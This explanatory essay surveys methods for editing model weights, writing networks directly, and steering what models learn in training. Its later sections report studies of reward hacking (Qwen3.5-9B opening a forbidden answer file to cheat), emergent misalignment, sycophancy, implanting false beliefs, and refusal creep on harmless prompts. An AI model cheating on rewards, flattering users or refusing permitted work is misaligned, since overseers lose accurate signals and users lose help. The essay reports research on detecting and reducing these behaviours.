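Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method for writing a single fact, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in their 2022 paper *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where a model retrieves a fact, they garbled the subject's name in a prompt, restored the original activations one at a time, and checked which ones brought back the right answer. MLP layers in the middle of the network mattered most, at the last token of the subject's name, so ROME edits one of those layers.

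The method treats the layer's output matrix, W_down, as a lookup table. The activations of the layer's neurons form the key, k, and the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream is the value, Wk. On the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the key produces a value from which later layers can work out that the tower is in Paris. To move the tower to Rome, the editor averages the key over several short texts that end with the name, which gives k\*. Gradient descent then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome", while the weights stay as they are. The weights change only in the last step:

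W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

C is a table of how strongly each pair of neurons fires together on ordinary text. The added term is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. It responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes this family of edits as low-rank updates computed from statistics of the model's forward passes and from target vectors found using gradients.

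An example with two neurons shows how such an edit affects other facts. Suppose W has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and C is the identity matrix for now. The Eiffel Tower has the key k\* = (1, 0), and its new value is v\* = (1, 5). The edit changes the value for each key by v\* − Wk\* multiplied by that key's overlap with k\*.

| Key | Overlap with k\* | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
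| Eiffel Tower (1, 0) | 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 5) |
| Aspirin (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Louvre (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (2.6, 2.2) | (1.4, 4.6) |

The edit gives the tower exactly the value the editor chose and leaves aspirin unchanged, because aspirin's key is perpendicular to the tower's. The Louvre receives 60% of the change meant for the tower, so the model may now put the museum in Rome as well, or give an answer that fits neither Rome nor Paris.

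The matrix C is meant to limit this damage. If the Louvre's key is common in ordinary text, C might have the rows (2.08, 1.44) and (1.44, 2.92). The Louvre's share of the change then drops from 60% to 21%, but aspirin's share becomes −49%, which moves its value from (1, 2) to about (2, 0). With only two dimensions, the formula protects the common key at the expense of the rare one. Real models have many more dimensions, so the typical disturbance is far smaller. For example, a key in GPT-2 XL, one of the models that Meng and colleagues edited, has 6,400 numbers. Some disturbance remains, however, and it matters more when an editor writes many facts one after another.

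Locating the fact has also turned out to matter less than it seemed to. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) reported that the layer where this kind of tracing finds a fact is a poor guide to the layer where an edit works best. Similarly, in steering, the SAE features that detected a concept well were often not the ones that produced it.

### Does the rest of the model follow?

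An edit to one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then people near it mostly speak Italian and a visitor from Paris has to cross a border to see it. Two groups tested in 2023 whether edits carry over to such consequences. Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain an edited fact to others, and found that models that repeated the new fact correctly mostly failed when a question required another step. Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and got a similar result. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights.

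One possible reason is that a ROME edit takes effect only when the tower's name produces the tower's key at one particular layer. A question about "the best-known work of Gustave Eiffel's company" may activate the model's representation of the tower only in a later layer, too late to retrieve the new value. The edit also doesn't change the key for Rome, so it doesn't help the model include the tower when asked to list Rome's landmarks.

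*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) measures how deeply a model holds an implanted fact. The researchers tested whether the model uses the fact in related contexts, including estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it sticks to the fact when challenged or told to scrutinise its own beliefs. They also used probes to compare the model's internal representations of implanted statements and statements it learned in the usual way. Prompting and direct edits to the weights failed to implant facts deeply. Synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes many documents that take the false fact for granted and the researchers train the target model on them, often succeeded. But even with this method, facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world stayed brittle, and the researchers could use probes to distinguish them from facts the model had learned normally.

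The successful method is ordinary training on text, so the result is a setback for editing in the narrow sense. The result makes sense because a few thousand documents train many associations together, whereas a rank-one edit stores only one. The documents mention the tower's neighbours, its history and the tram that stops outside it. More recent edits, written by AI agents, haven't clearly overcome the limit of rank-one edits. *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) reports that earlier agents could teach models facts and rules, but that the models could already use these when they were given in the prompt.

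### Rewriting one component

ROME adds a rank-one matrix to a layer whose existing contents remain unknown. Parameter decomposition starts from the other end, by splitting the existing matrices into rank-one pieces that a person can look at and edit. In Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the Goodfire team applied the idea to a whole language model, though a very small one. It has 67 million weights in four layers, and the team trained it for the purpose. They write each weight matrix as

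W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where v_c is the direction that component c reads, u_c is the direction it writes, and Δ is a small remainder. They allowed for 38,912 components across 24 matrices, of which about 10,000 ended up doing anything. An average token uses 205 of them, about 2%.

Many sets of rank-one components add up to the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. The researchers train a second network to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each component matters for each token. They push these scores down so that as few components as possible count as important, but removing the rest, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the model's predictions.

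The words "in any combination" are there because components can cancel each other out. Suppose that, on some token, one component adds 3 to a number and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so someone who tested only that removal would conclude that neither matters, but removing just one shifts the number by 3. There are too many combinations to test them all, so during training an optimiser searches for the removals that change the model's output most, and the researchers adjust the components so that even these removals have little effect. This search gives the method its name, adversarial parameter decomposition.

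The result improves on earlier tools but is not a complete list of the model's parts. With the unimportant components removed or randomly weakened, the model predicts only as well as the original did after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on how they are removed. The damaging search disturbs the output moderately after 20 steps and ruins it after 160. For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six components raises this to 0.895, but when the search brings back the other components in the worst proportions, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six components are enough to produce the word, but they don't fully explain how the model chooses it, because many others suppress competing predictions. An edit could disturb those other components.

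For their demonstration, Braun and colleagues made the model predict that every emoticon is a surprised face. After a colon that begins an emoticon, it should write the letter "o". The same colon in a recipe or a line of code should have no such effect, so the edit can't just tie the colon to the letter. The researchers found six components in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and to little else. They took one of these, kept the direction it reads, and pointed the direction it writes at "o":

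W′ = W + (u_new − u_c) v_cᵀ

Like ROME's formula, this multiplies a change in what the layer writes by a row that determines when the layer writes it. ROME computes the row from one subject's key, whereas the row here is an emoticon detector the model had already learned.

The edit worked as intended. The researchers measured its side effects by comparing the edited and original models' predictions on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on text from across the dataset where the component played no part. For comparison, they trained LoRAs on the same matrix with a penalty for side effects. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the surrounding tokens less than the manual edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls the edit "precise and predictable" and its side effects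 similarly low to those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges a performance gap.

The manual edit therefore has the advantage when examples are scarce. Even then, the LoRAs had help from the decomposition, because the researchers used the emoticon component to find the training examples. But the choice of emoticons favored the edit. The researchers chose them because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to nothing else, and they call the example cherry-picked. The edit was also the first editing technique they tried, and a better choice of direction might disturb the last layer less. The model could already write ":o", so the edit changed what it tends to write.

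### Compiling a program

Writing a whole skill into the weights requires knowing the computation that performs it. Once someone has written that computation as a program, a compiler can translate it into weights. Lindner and colleagues built such a compiler, Tracr, in 2023. It takes programs in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute, and produces the weights of a transformer that runs them.

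A short program might compute, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "x a x b" it outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Tracr reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable in the program. An MLP layer writes 1 into the first variable wherever the letter is "x" and 0 elsewhere. An attention head then attends equally to every position so far, which averages the ones and zeros, and writes the result into the second variable. The network is correct without any training because Tracr translates the program correctly.

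Lindner and colleagues wanted such networks for testing interpretability tools. Nobody knows the right answer for a trained network, but a tool that fails to find the "x" counter in a network built around one is flawed. A person has to write the program in RASP before the compiler can translate it. The new development in November 2026 was that a general-purpose language model could write the program from a description of the task and translate it itself.

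### Networks written in one reply

The MIT group behind the Qwen3.5-0.8B edit also gave GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of three games from MinAtar, a collection of miniature Atari games, and asked it to write the weights of a network to play each one. One of the games was Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play while the ball knocks out bricks. Astra had to write all 20,486 weights of the Breakout network in a single reply, without running code or testing the network, and the network scored 517.

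Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment within days. The table includes scores for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for training a network through trial and reward. These scores are the MIT group's, as listed by Kundu, for networks of the same shape after 100 million and 500 million steps of play.

| Game | Astra, MIT | Astra, Turing Institute | PPO, 100M steps | PPO, 500M steps |
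|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 514, 550, 307 | 16 | 25 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 6 | 89 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 (average) | 26 | 55 |

To check that Astra hadn't remembered a Breakout network from its training data, the Turing researchers asked it for networks to play two versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one mirrored left to right and one upside down. The network for standard Breakout scored 0.5 and 0 on these, while the networks Astra wrote for them averaged 515, so Astra was clearly working from the code. Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote two networks that scored about 450 on the mirrored game, but in five of nine runs it used its whole output allowance on thinking and produced no weights.

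The gap between 517 and 25 overstates the advantage of writing over training. After 500 million steps, the trained network was far ahead on Seaquest and slightly ahead on Asterix. The Breakout baseline is probably weak as well. Goworek and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a tuned version of PPO scored about 679 on MinAtar Breakout, though they warn that the two set-ups may count points differently. The experiment shows that Astra can write a good Breakout network, but not that writing beats training done well.

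Only 815 of the written network's 20,486 weights are non-zero, and many of these are in the hundreds, up to 1,000. In a network trained with PPO, nearly all the weights are non-zero, and half are smaller than 0.08. The written network uses six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two track the ball's direction, and four predict the column where the ball will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network doesn't use any information about the bricks.

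Large weights turn a smooth network into a set of switches. In a made-up version of the last step, let c be the column where the ball will land and p the paddle's column, and let the three possible moves have these scores:

left = 200(p − c), right = 200(c − p), stay = 100

The three formulas express an if-then rule as weights. If the ball will land in column 7 and the paddle is in column 4, "right" scores 600 and wins by a wide margin. If the paddle is already in place, both directions score 0 and "stay" wins. Because columns are whole numbers, the top two scores are never close.

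To check that Astra's network works this way, the Turing group had two models translate it back into code. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra were each given the weights, the rules and the game's source code, told not to run the network, and asked to write a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Weaker networks, including one by Claude Opus 4.5 that scored 1, were also translated into programs that matched their moves, including their mistakes.

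The history also fits this explanation, since models learned to write the strategy a generation before they learned to express it in weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program for Breakout that scored 580, but the weights it wrote scored only about 31. Some performance is still lost in the conversion, as Astra's networks score only half to two thirds as much as its own programs.

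Kundu found the same with Claude Opus 5.5 on different control tasks. Without any trial runs, the model wrote networks that beat PPO on four of five tasks when PPO was still early in training, at 100,000 steps out of at least five million. Every network it wrote implemented a controller known from textbooks.

Go seems a harder case, because nobody has a short rule for playing it well. Astra wrote a network with six hidden layers of 512 units for the 9×9 board. It worked in a Python session where it could analyse weights freely but run the network only in limited batches. With no batches, its network beat two small PPO networks. With 50, it beat a PPO network of its own size that had trained on 20 million games, and won 55.2% of its practice games. Claude's version, written by Kundu's method with no trial games, won 85–94% of its games against three PPO opponents. These opponents were much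 weaker than Astra's, since the largest had trained on only 0.71 million games. A few sensible rules, such as capturing stones when possible, may be enough to win many games against opponents this weak, and neither result shows how the networks would do against a competent human player.

### Where nobody can write the program

Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits. As with the games, Astra had to answer in one reply, with no tools and no access to the images. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units and took images of 28 by 28 pixels as input.

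| Classifier | Correct on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Guessing | about 10% |
| Astra's written networks (three runs) | 55.7%, 47.2%, 46.0% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Same network shape, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra designed its networks sensibly. The first layer detects strokes, bars and closed loops, and the second compares these with several hand-drawn variants of each digit. The networks worked reasonably well for 0 and 1 but recognised only about one in five 9s. They did equally well when the Turing group asked for digits rotated by a quarter turn, so Astra wasn't reproducing a memorised solution here either.

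Breakout and digit recognition differ in where the right weights come from. In Breakout, each weight carries out a step of a rule, so anyone who knows the rule can derive the weight. The value 200 in the made-up formulas could as well be 150 or 1,000. For a 9, the weight on a pixel should depend on how often people's pens pass through that spot when they write a 9, and how often when they write a 4 or a 7. These frequencies describe thousands of people's handwriting, and nobody knows them from memory or can deduce them from the idea of a 9. A few lines of code can measure them, and the average-image method does only that.

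The experiment therefore withheld the images, which the task depends on. A writer with access to them could compute the averages and get at least 82%, but that would be fitting weights to data, which is a form of training. Recognizing digits is also the only fuzzy task the group tried. The result still seems likely to carry over to most uses of neural networks, since people usually turn to them for problems they couldn't program.

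*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) compared programs and weights on a larger scale. It used 20 unpublished puzzle games, so that no model could have seen them before. The models read a game's source code and had to produce a player that could handle new levels. When they had to supply the 57,289 weights of a fixed network, the best model solved 56% of the new levels. When they could write Python instead, the four strongest solved 97–100%. When they could design their own networks, the same four solved 68–90%. These networks were in effect programs encoded as weights, with about 93% of the parameters set to zero and most of the rest set to small whole numbers or powers of two.

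Written networks did generalise better than trained ones. Networks of the fixed shape that were trained on the levels shown to the writers solved at most 11% of new levels, and when the games' colours and shapes changed, they failed even on the levels they had trained on. The same change lowered the written networks' scores by at most 8 points. Lehmann points out that the gap mostly reflects a difference in information, because the writers had read the games' source code and the trained networks had seen only 15 to 30 starting positions per game.

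One hope was that a language model could write a network with a decent strategy, which training would then refine. This failed in Lehmann's tests. PPO's first update removed most of a written network's success, and random noise of the same size did equal damage. Running the networks with slightly less precise arithmetic changed the decisions of 11 out of 60. When two of three writers produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise, PPO's first update was also larger and still broke them. A trained network spreads its behaviour over many small weights and can usually tolerate a small error in each.

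### Programs inside a language model

None of these written networks is a language model. They choose moves in a game, steer a simulated vehicle or sort images. The largest, the Go networks, have about 1.5 million weights, roughly 1/500 as many as Qwen3.5-0.8B. Tracr produces transformers, but each runs one short program. Predicting text is even less well defined than recognising digits, and nobody has shown that a model can write the weights for it from scratch. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested agents on 42 tasks with networks of 2,000 to seven billion weights. The agents could write working control policies without running them, but could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

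Researchers can, though, put a written program inside an existing language model, and Rivadeneira Quintero has taken this furthest. He had Claude Opus 5.5, running as a coding agent, add attention heads and neurons to two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B. The agent could run the model only 50 times per session (in batches of up to 512 prompts) and did not fit any weights to example answers. One of its modules multiplies numbers of up to 20 digits, using 100 new attention heads and 6,252 new neurons in the first 12 of Qwen's 28 layers. On a test he had sealed beforehand, such modules were right 100.0% of the time at the lengths the unedited model couldn't do, although the agent had never run the model on numbers longer than six digits. A LoRA trained on a comparable number of practice examples got at most 2.1% right.

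The new parts sit behind a gate, which solves much of the problem that the two-neuron example showed for ROME. If m(h) is what the new parts compute from the residual stream h, the layer adds

g(h) × m(h), with a gate such as g(h) = max(0, a·h − b)

The vector a picks out the trigger and b is a threshold. In the earlier example, the Louvre's overlap with the Eiffel Tower was 0.6, and the Louvre received 60% of the change. With a threshold of 0.9, the gate would output max(0, 0.6 − 0.9) = 0, so the Louvre would receive none of it. On about a million tokens of Wikipedia text, the multiplying model and the original made identical predictions. The editors that Skianis and Likas studied used a similar method in their sparsest edits, writing into nearly silent neurons keyed to the format of the prompt.

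Some of these modules do add an ability, judging by hard attempts to get the same skill out of the unedited model. The evidence for multiplication is a little weaker than it looks, because the step-by-step attempts had a length limit. In the example Rivadeneira Quintero shows, the unedited Qwen used all 2,048 tokens without giving an answer. The evidence is stronger for a puzzle in which people repeatedly swap objects and the model must say who ends up with what. Qwen stayed within five points of guessing even when it reasoned step by step or had the method explained in its prompt, while all five modules written for the puzzle scored at least 90%. This is consistent with the idea that adjusting a model's existing features only releases what is already there, since the agent left those features alone and added new circuits beside them. The skill came from the agent, and partly from a manual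 that described working designs for three of the five kinds of task in the main study. The agent devised the circuits for the other two on its own.

Rivadeneira Quintero also combined modules for six reasoning puzzles in one copy of Qwen. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 24 such tasks, rose from 19.95 to 41.05, above the 35.01 of the version with seven billion weights. The whole gain came from those six puzzles, and he doesn't claim that the model improved in general. In the main study, five of 50 sessions ended without a module, and four of the 45 finished modules had small side effects. Some modules also lost accuracy when he reworded the questions, as one would expect of a program that depends on a particular form of input.

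His addition circuits scored 100% on every length up to 30 digits, but they have a more instructive flaw. They can pass a carry through only five to eight consecutive columns that add up to 9, depending on the session, before they may fail. In 123,456 + 876,544, for example, the carry from the last column has to pass through five such columns. Random test problems hardly ever contain a run like this, because each column has a one in ten chance of adding up to 9. Three tests of 3,000 problems each, spread evenly over the 30 lengths, would together contain about one run of five on average. The test did not reveal the flaw, but the agent reported it from the design of the circuit, where a person can also check it.

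## Choosing what a model learns during training

Training can find statistical patterns that nobody could write into a digit recogniser by hand, but it also picks up whatever else is in the data. Goodfire's intentional design still relies on training instead of hand-coding, but uses features to select what the model learns.

### Maths in the voice of a pirate

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), chief scientist Tom McGrath gives the example of text in which basic maths is worked through in pirate speech. A model trained on a lot of this text gets better at maths, which is a capability, and starts to talk like a pirate all the time, which is a disposition. Ordinary training offers no way to teach the model the maths without the pirate speech, or the reverse.

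McGrath's first step is to find out which features the text would strengthen. Training tries to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the text. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers and calculates how each activation and weight affects the loss. At each token this gives a gradient g in the residual stream. It points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest, so training pushes the activations roughly the opposite way. For an SAE feature with direction d_f and strength z_f, the score is:

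score_f = average over tokens of z_f (g · d_f)

In a made-up model with three numbers per activation, pirate speech has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a strength of 2, and maths has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 1. If the gradient at some token is (−0.5, −0.5, −0.2), pirate speech scores 2 × (−0.7) = −1.4 and maths scores 1 × (−0.46) = −0.46. A negative score means more of the feature would lower the loss. Training on this token will therefore tend to strengthen both features, with pirate speech strengthened about three times as much as maths.

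McGrath's chart of such an update shows that the text also strengthens features nobody intended to train, including one for encouraging language and one for phrases that begin with "So". A developer could then say in plain English that the model should stop talking like a pirate, and software could find the features with matching labels and keep their contribution to the update out of the weights. McGrath also imagines using a language model to review every training example and determine, based on a written constitution, what the trained model should learn from it.

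The essay gives no measurements for the pirate example, and McGrath calls this way of reading gradients "somewhat hacky". He also admits that a developer could solve this toy problem with paired examples of pirate and ordinary answers. The score depends on labels, which have misled researchers in both steering and removal. Because the calculation multiplies by the feature's strength, a feature that is inactive on the text scores zero even when the gradient aligns closely with the feature's direction.

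### Why blocking a direction fails

The obvious way to drop the pirate speech is to subtract its direction from the gradient:

g′ = g − (g · d)d

In the example, this turns (−0.5, −0.5, −0.2) into (−0.08, 0.06, −0.2), which has no component along the pirate direction. But the training text still has "ahoy" where the model predicts "hello", so the loss stays high. Any other direction that is active on pirate text and that later layers can turn into "ahoy" will lower the loss, so the following gradients will point toward it. A space of thousands of dimensions has many candidates. McGrath says the model eventually learns a new way to express the concept.

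Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, work out the mathematics for a closely related case, in which the researcher removes the direction from the activations instead of the gradient. Their smallest model has an encoder W, a fixed projection P that deletes the unwanted direction, and an output layer w. If W_u is the column of W that reads the unwanted feature x_u, and δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's prediction, then training changes that column at the rate:

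dW_u/dt = −(Pw) E(δ x_u)

E is the average over the training examples. The column doesn't grow along the deleted direction. In the remaining space, it grows in proportion to the correlation between the model's errors and the unwanted feature. That correlation is strongest just after the deletion, because the model has lost something it was using to predict. With squared loss, the initial speed is |Pw| × β, where β is the size of the feature's coefficient in the best linear prediction. For example, if |Pw| is 0.5, a new encoding initially grows at speed 1 when β is 2 and at 0.05 when β is 0.1.

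In a simulation of this model, the correlation between the unwanted feature and the output layer's input rose from 0.02 to 0.61 after the deletion. Finding and deleting the new direction as well doesn't reliably help. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small residual network, with one run per setting. When they repeated the deletion at least every ten steps, a linear probe found almost no trace of the feature, but the network's accuracy was still 0.80, above the maximum of 0.652 possible without the feature. The feature had survived in products with other features, where only a nonlinear method could detect it.

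Goodfire's slogan for avoiding this contest is "not fighting backprop." The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, describes the principle as shaping the loss so that ordinary training leads to the intended result. Blocking an unwanted lesson leaves it just as useful for lowering the loss. The methods below mostly try to remove that usefulness or to control which weights store the lesson.

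### Concept ablation and preventative steering

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. They use an SAE or a statistical summary of the activations to find directions for an unwanted concept, and a person or a model checks what each direction means. They then delete these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, but not afterwards.

Casademunt and colleagues mainly tested their method on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They report that the method changed this disposition, making such answers about ten times rarer, without changing the training data or hurting performance on the narrow task.

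The formula above suggests why this deletion can work when the pirate one fails. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, so general malice adds little to its predictions, β is small, and training does little to rebuild the concept. Pirate speech is different because nothing else predicts "ahoy". McGrath's warning likewise applies when the data imply that the model needs the concept. If this explanation is right, concept ablation suits lessons that are incidental to the data, though a long enough training run might still gradually undo the ablation.

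Preventative steering adds a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so the model doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data. It uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025 for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. Given a plain description of a trait, software collects the model's activations when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the vector is the difference between the two averages, taken from the layer where steering works best.

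Suppose m is the strength of a trait in the model, which starts at 1, and the training answers show the trait at 5. With the loss (5 − m)², training starts at a loss of 16 and raises m to 5. If the researchers add 4 units of the persona vector during training, the loss becomes (5 − (m + 4))², which is already zero at m = 1, so m stays at 1 and is still there after they remove the vector. If they add 6 units instead, training lowers m to −1, and the finished model shows less of the trait than the original did. The amount of the vector they add therefore matters, as it does in ordinary steering.

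Chen and colleagues found that preventative steering limited unwanted changes in a model's character and reduced its general ability less than steering after fine-tuning did. Fel and colleagues later used the method as a baseline for reducing flattery and got moderate results. Both concept ablation and preventative steering require somebody to name the unwanted trait in advance, or at least recognise it in a list of directions.

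### Gradient routing

Gradient routing, from Alex Cloud and colleagues (2024), lets the model learn the unwanted material but controls which weights store it. The researcher splits the weights into blocks and gives each training example a mask, with one number per block that multiplies that block's gradient. Suppose a virology text would change block A by 0.3 and block B by 0.5. With the mask (0, 1), A doesn't change and B changes by 0.5. If all virology texts have this mask, the knowledge should collect in B, and deleting B after training should remove it.

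Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits and routed 0–4 into one half of its internal code and 5–9 into the other. They also used routing to concentrate knowledge of virology in one part of a language model with about 700 million weights, then deleted that part. The labels don't have to be complete, because once that part handles virology during training, it also responds to virology texts that nobody labelled. This leaves less error for the rest of the model to correct, so the rest learns less about virology.

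Routing is the only method in this group that aims mainly at a capability. It also depends least on interpretability, because the researcher chooses by labelling texts rather than by finding a feature. Routing and filtering the training data both require a decision before training starts, but only routing leaves the developer a choice afterwards, such as keeping B in a version for vetted virologists.

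### Rewards from a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports the first measured result from Goodfire's own programme. It uses reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination, which means stating false claims as fact. Checking claims by web search is slow and expensive, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro do it for a limited set of answers and trained probes to imitate its verdicts.

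The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, with 12 billion weights, answering questions that call for long and fact-heavy replies. One probe marks each checkable claim and another estimates whether it is false. If the estimate is high enough, the software opens a separate conversation in which the model must keep, retract or correct the claim. Two further probes grade the retractions and corrections, and the reward is:

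reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores the first two factors. Because the three factors are multiplied, an unreadable correction gets almost no reward even if it scores well on the probe.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the trained model. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, explains why this doesn't count as fighting backprop. No gradient passes through the probes, and changes to the trained model's activations can't affect the score, so the model can increase its reward only by writing different text. It could still learn to write text that the probes score too highly, but Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of that over 360 training steps.

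Goodfire reports a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but only 10 points of that come from the trained model hallucinating less by default. Another 35 points come from inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes it, which keeps later claims from building on earlier mistakes. The remaining 13 come from the corrections and retractions. The full reduction also requires sampling 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose the best one. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections already hallucinated roughly 31% less, so training accounts for about half of the result at most. A developer who uses the trained model without monitoring or corrections gets only the 10% reduction.

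Even with that setup, the monitor caught only 56% of the hallucinations. Of those it caught, the model correctly fixed 22% and retracted 36%, and it mishandled the rest. Gemini both produced the training labels and scored the final results, so its consistent errors would not show up, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

The side effects look small. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not just learned to make fewer claims. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest drop was two points, on MMLU. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

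This mostly changed the model's disposition. It became more careful, but the probes add no facts, so its corrections had to come from what it already knew. This fits a test in which the researchers drew 256 candidate corrections from the untrained model. Choosing among them with the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than asking Gemma to grade its own candidates, so the activations contained better information for ranking the corrections than Gemma's stated grades did.

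### Rewarding the way a problem is solved

On 5 November 2026, Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, extended this approach from what a model says to how it solves a problem. They gave Qwen3.5-9B the Countdown puzzle, in which it combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target and told the model not to open target.txt, a file that held the exact number. The reward was 1 for a correct answer on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second, gradually less on later attempts, and 0 for failure.

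To detect cheating, the researchers used either a probe trained on the model's activations at permitted and forbidden file requests, or a difference of averages from made-up examples of honest and dishonest programming. For each attempt they took the highest reading M along this direction and compared it with the other attempts at the same puzzle, in groups of 32:

s = (M − group average) / group standard deviation

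new reward = old reward − 0.4s

If the group averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a correct attempt that peaks at 2.0 has s = 2, and its reward drops from 1 to 0.2. A correct attempt that peaks at 0.75 has s = −0.5, and its reward rises to 1.2. The penalty shrinks when the group's rewards vary less than they did at the start of training.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Opens the answer file, Countdown | Solves without it, Countdown | Opens the answer file, chess | Solves without it, chess |
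|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 15% | not given | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty read from the model itself | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty read from a frozen larger model | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 71% |

The figures are averages of three runs. Ordinary training taught the model to cheat every time within ten updates, and so did a penalty along a random direction, which shows that the choice of direction matters. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one run of three. The researchers never trained the model on the chess puzzles, which had their own forbidden file, so its cheating there carried over from a different task. The frozen reader in the last row was Qwen3.6-35B, which has about four times as many weights as the model it graded. Its advantage in chess may therefore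 come from its size as much as from being frozen.

The word "honest" could mislead here, because the target in every puzzle was the lowest number in the range, which the prompt never mentioned. According to the researchers, noticing this pattern was the only way to earn the maximum reward without using the file. The 96–98% therefore reflects both arithmetic skill and having noticed the pattern, and it doesn't show that the model became better at searching for an unknown target.

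The chess results are better, though inconclusive, evidence of a gain in capability. Before training, the model solved 26% of puzzles honestly and peeked in 30%, so it solved about 37% of those where it didn't peek. If the puzzles it peeked at were no harder than the others, not peeking would have raised its honest score to about 37%, well below the measured scores of 48–71%. But training on Countdown had also given the model practice at reading files and submitting answers, and nobody tested whether the original model could have matched those scores with a good prompt. The fall in peeking is clearly a change in disposition, but the rise in solving could be a change in either disposition or capability.

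In another experiment, Fel and colleagues made the internal score the whole reward, with a separate penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The score came from a direction for harmful answers in a frozen copy of the model. Training on this reward lowered a harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01 in Mistral-7B and in a version of Llama-3-8B stripped of its refusals. On one held-out set of harmless prompts, the share Mistral answered fell from 91% to 67%, though the researchers describe the side effect as a few more refusals. With much longer training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which score as harmless. These experiments used a single run per setting.

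### Penalising reliance

A reward can reduce an unwanted trait only if the answers it compares differ in that trait. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, can enter through data where no single example shows it. Fel and colleagues studied this in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers also publish its training data. One training stage uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the model favour the preferred one. Most of the preferred answers came from a large Qwen model and most of the rejected ones from a tiny one, and the large model is far more sycophantic. A language model asked to judge the data flagged fewer than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic, and in those pairs the sycophantic answer was more often the rejected one. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with a probe reduced the trained model's sycophancy only slightly.

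The remedy was to penalise the model for using its sycophancy feature when it compares two answers. Let s be the margin by which it prefers one answer, ∇s the slope of that margin with respect to the activation h, and v the sycophancy direction. The best version of the penalty adds this to the loss:

λ × average of [(∇s · v)(h · v)]²

If an answer has a value of 3 along the sycophancy direction and each unit adds 0.2 to the margin, the feature contributes 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36λ. Training can reduce the penalty by making the margin less sensitive to the feature or by weakening the feature itself.

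To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question, told it that its answer was wrong, and counted how often it gave in. With the penalty, this rate stayed close to its level before preference training, while the model still made nearly all the usual gains from that training on six benchmarks. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion weights. Two other versions failed, and the researchers can only guess why some methods work here and others don't. The experiment comes close to McGrath's pirate example, since the model kept the capability gains from a dataset without picking up a disposition that came with them.

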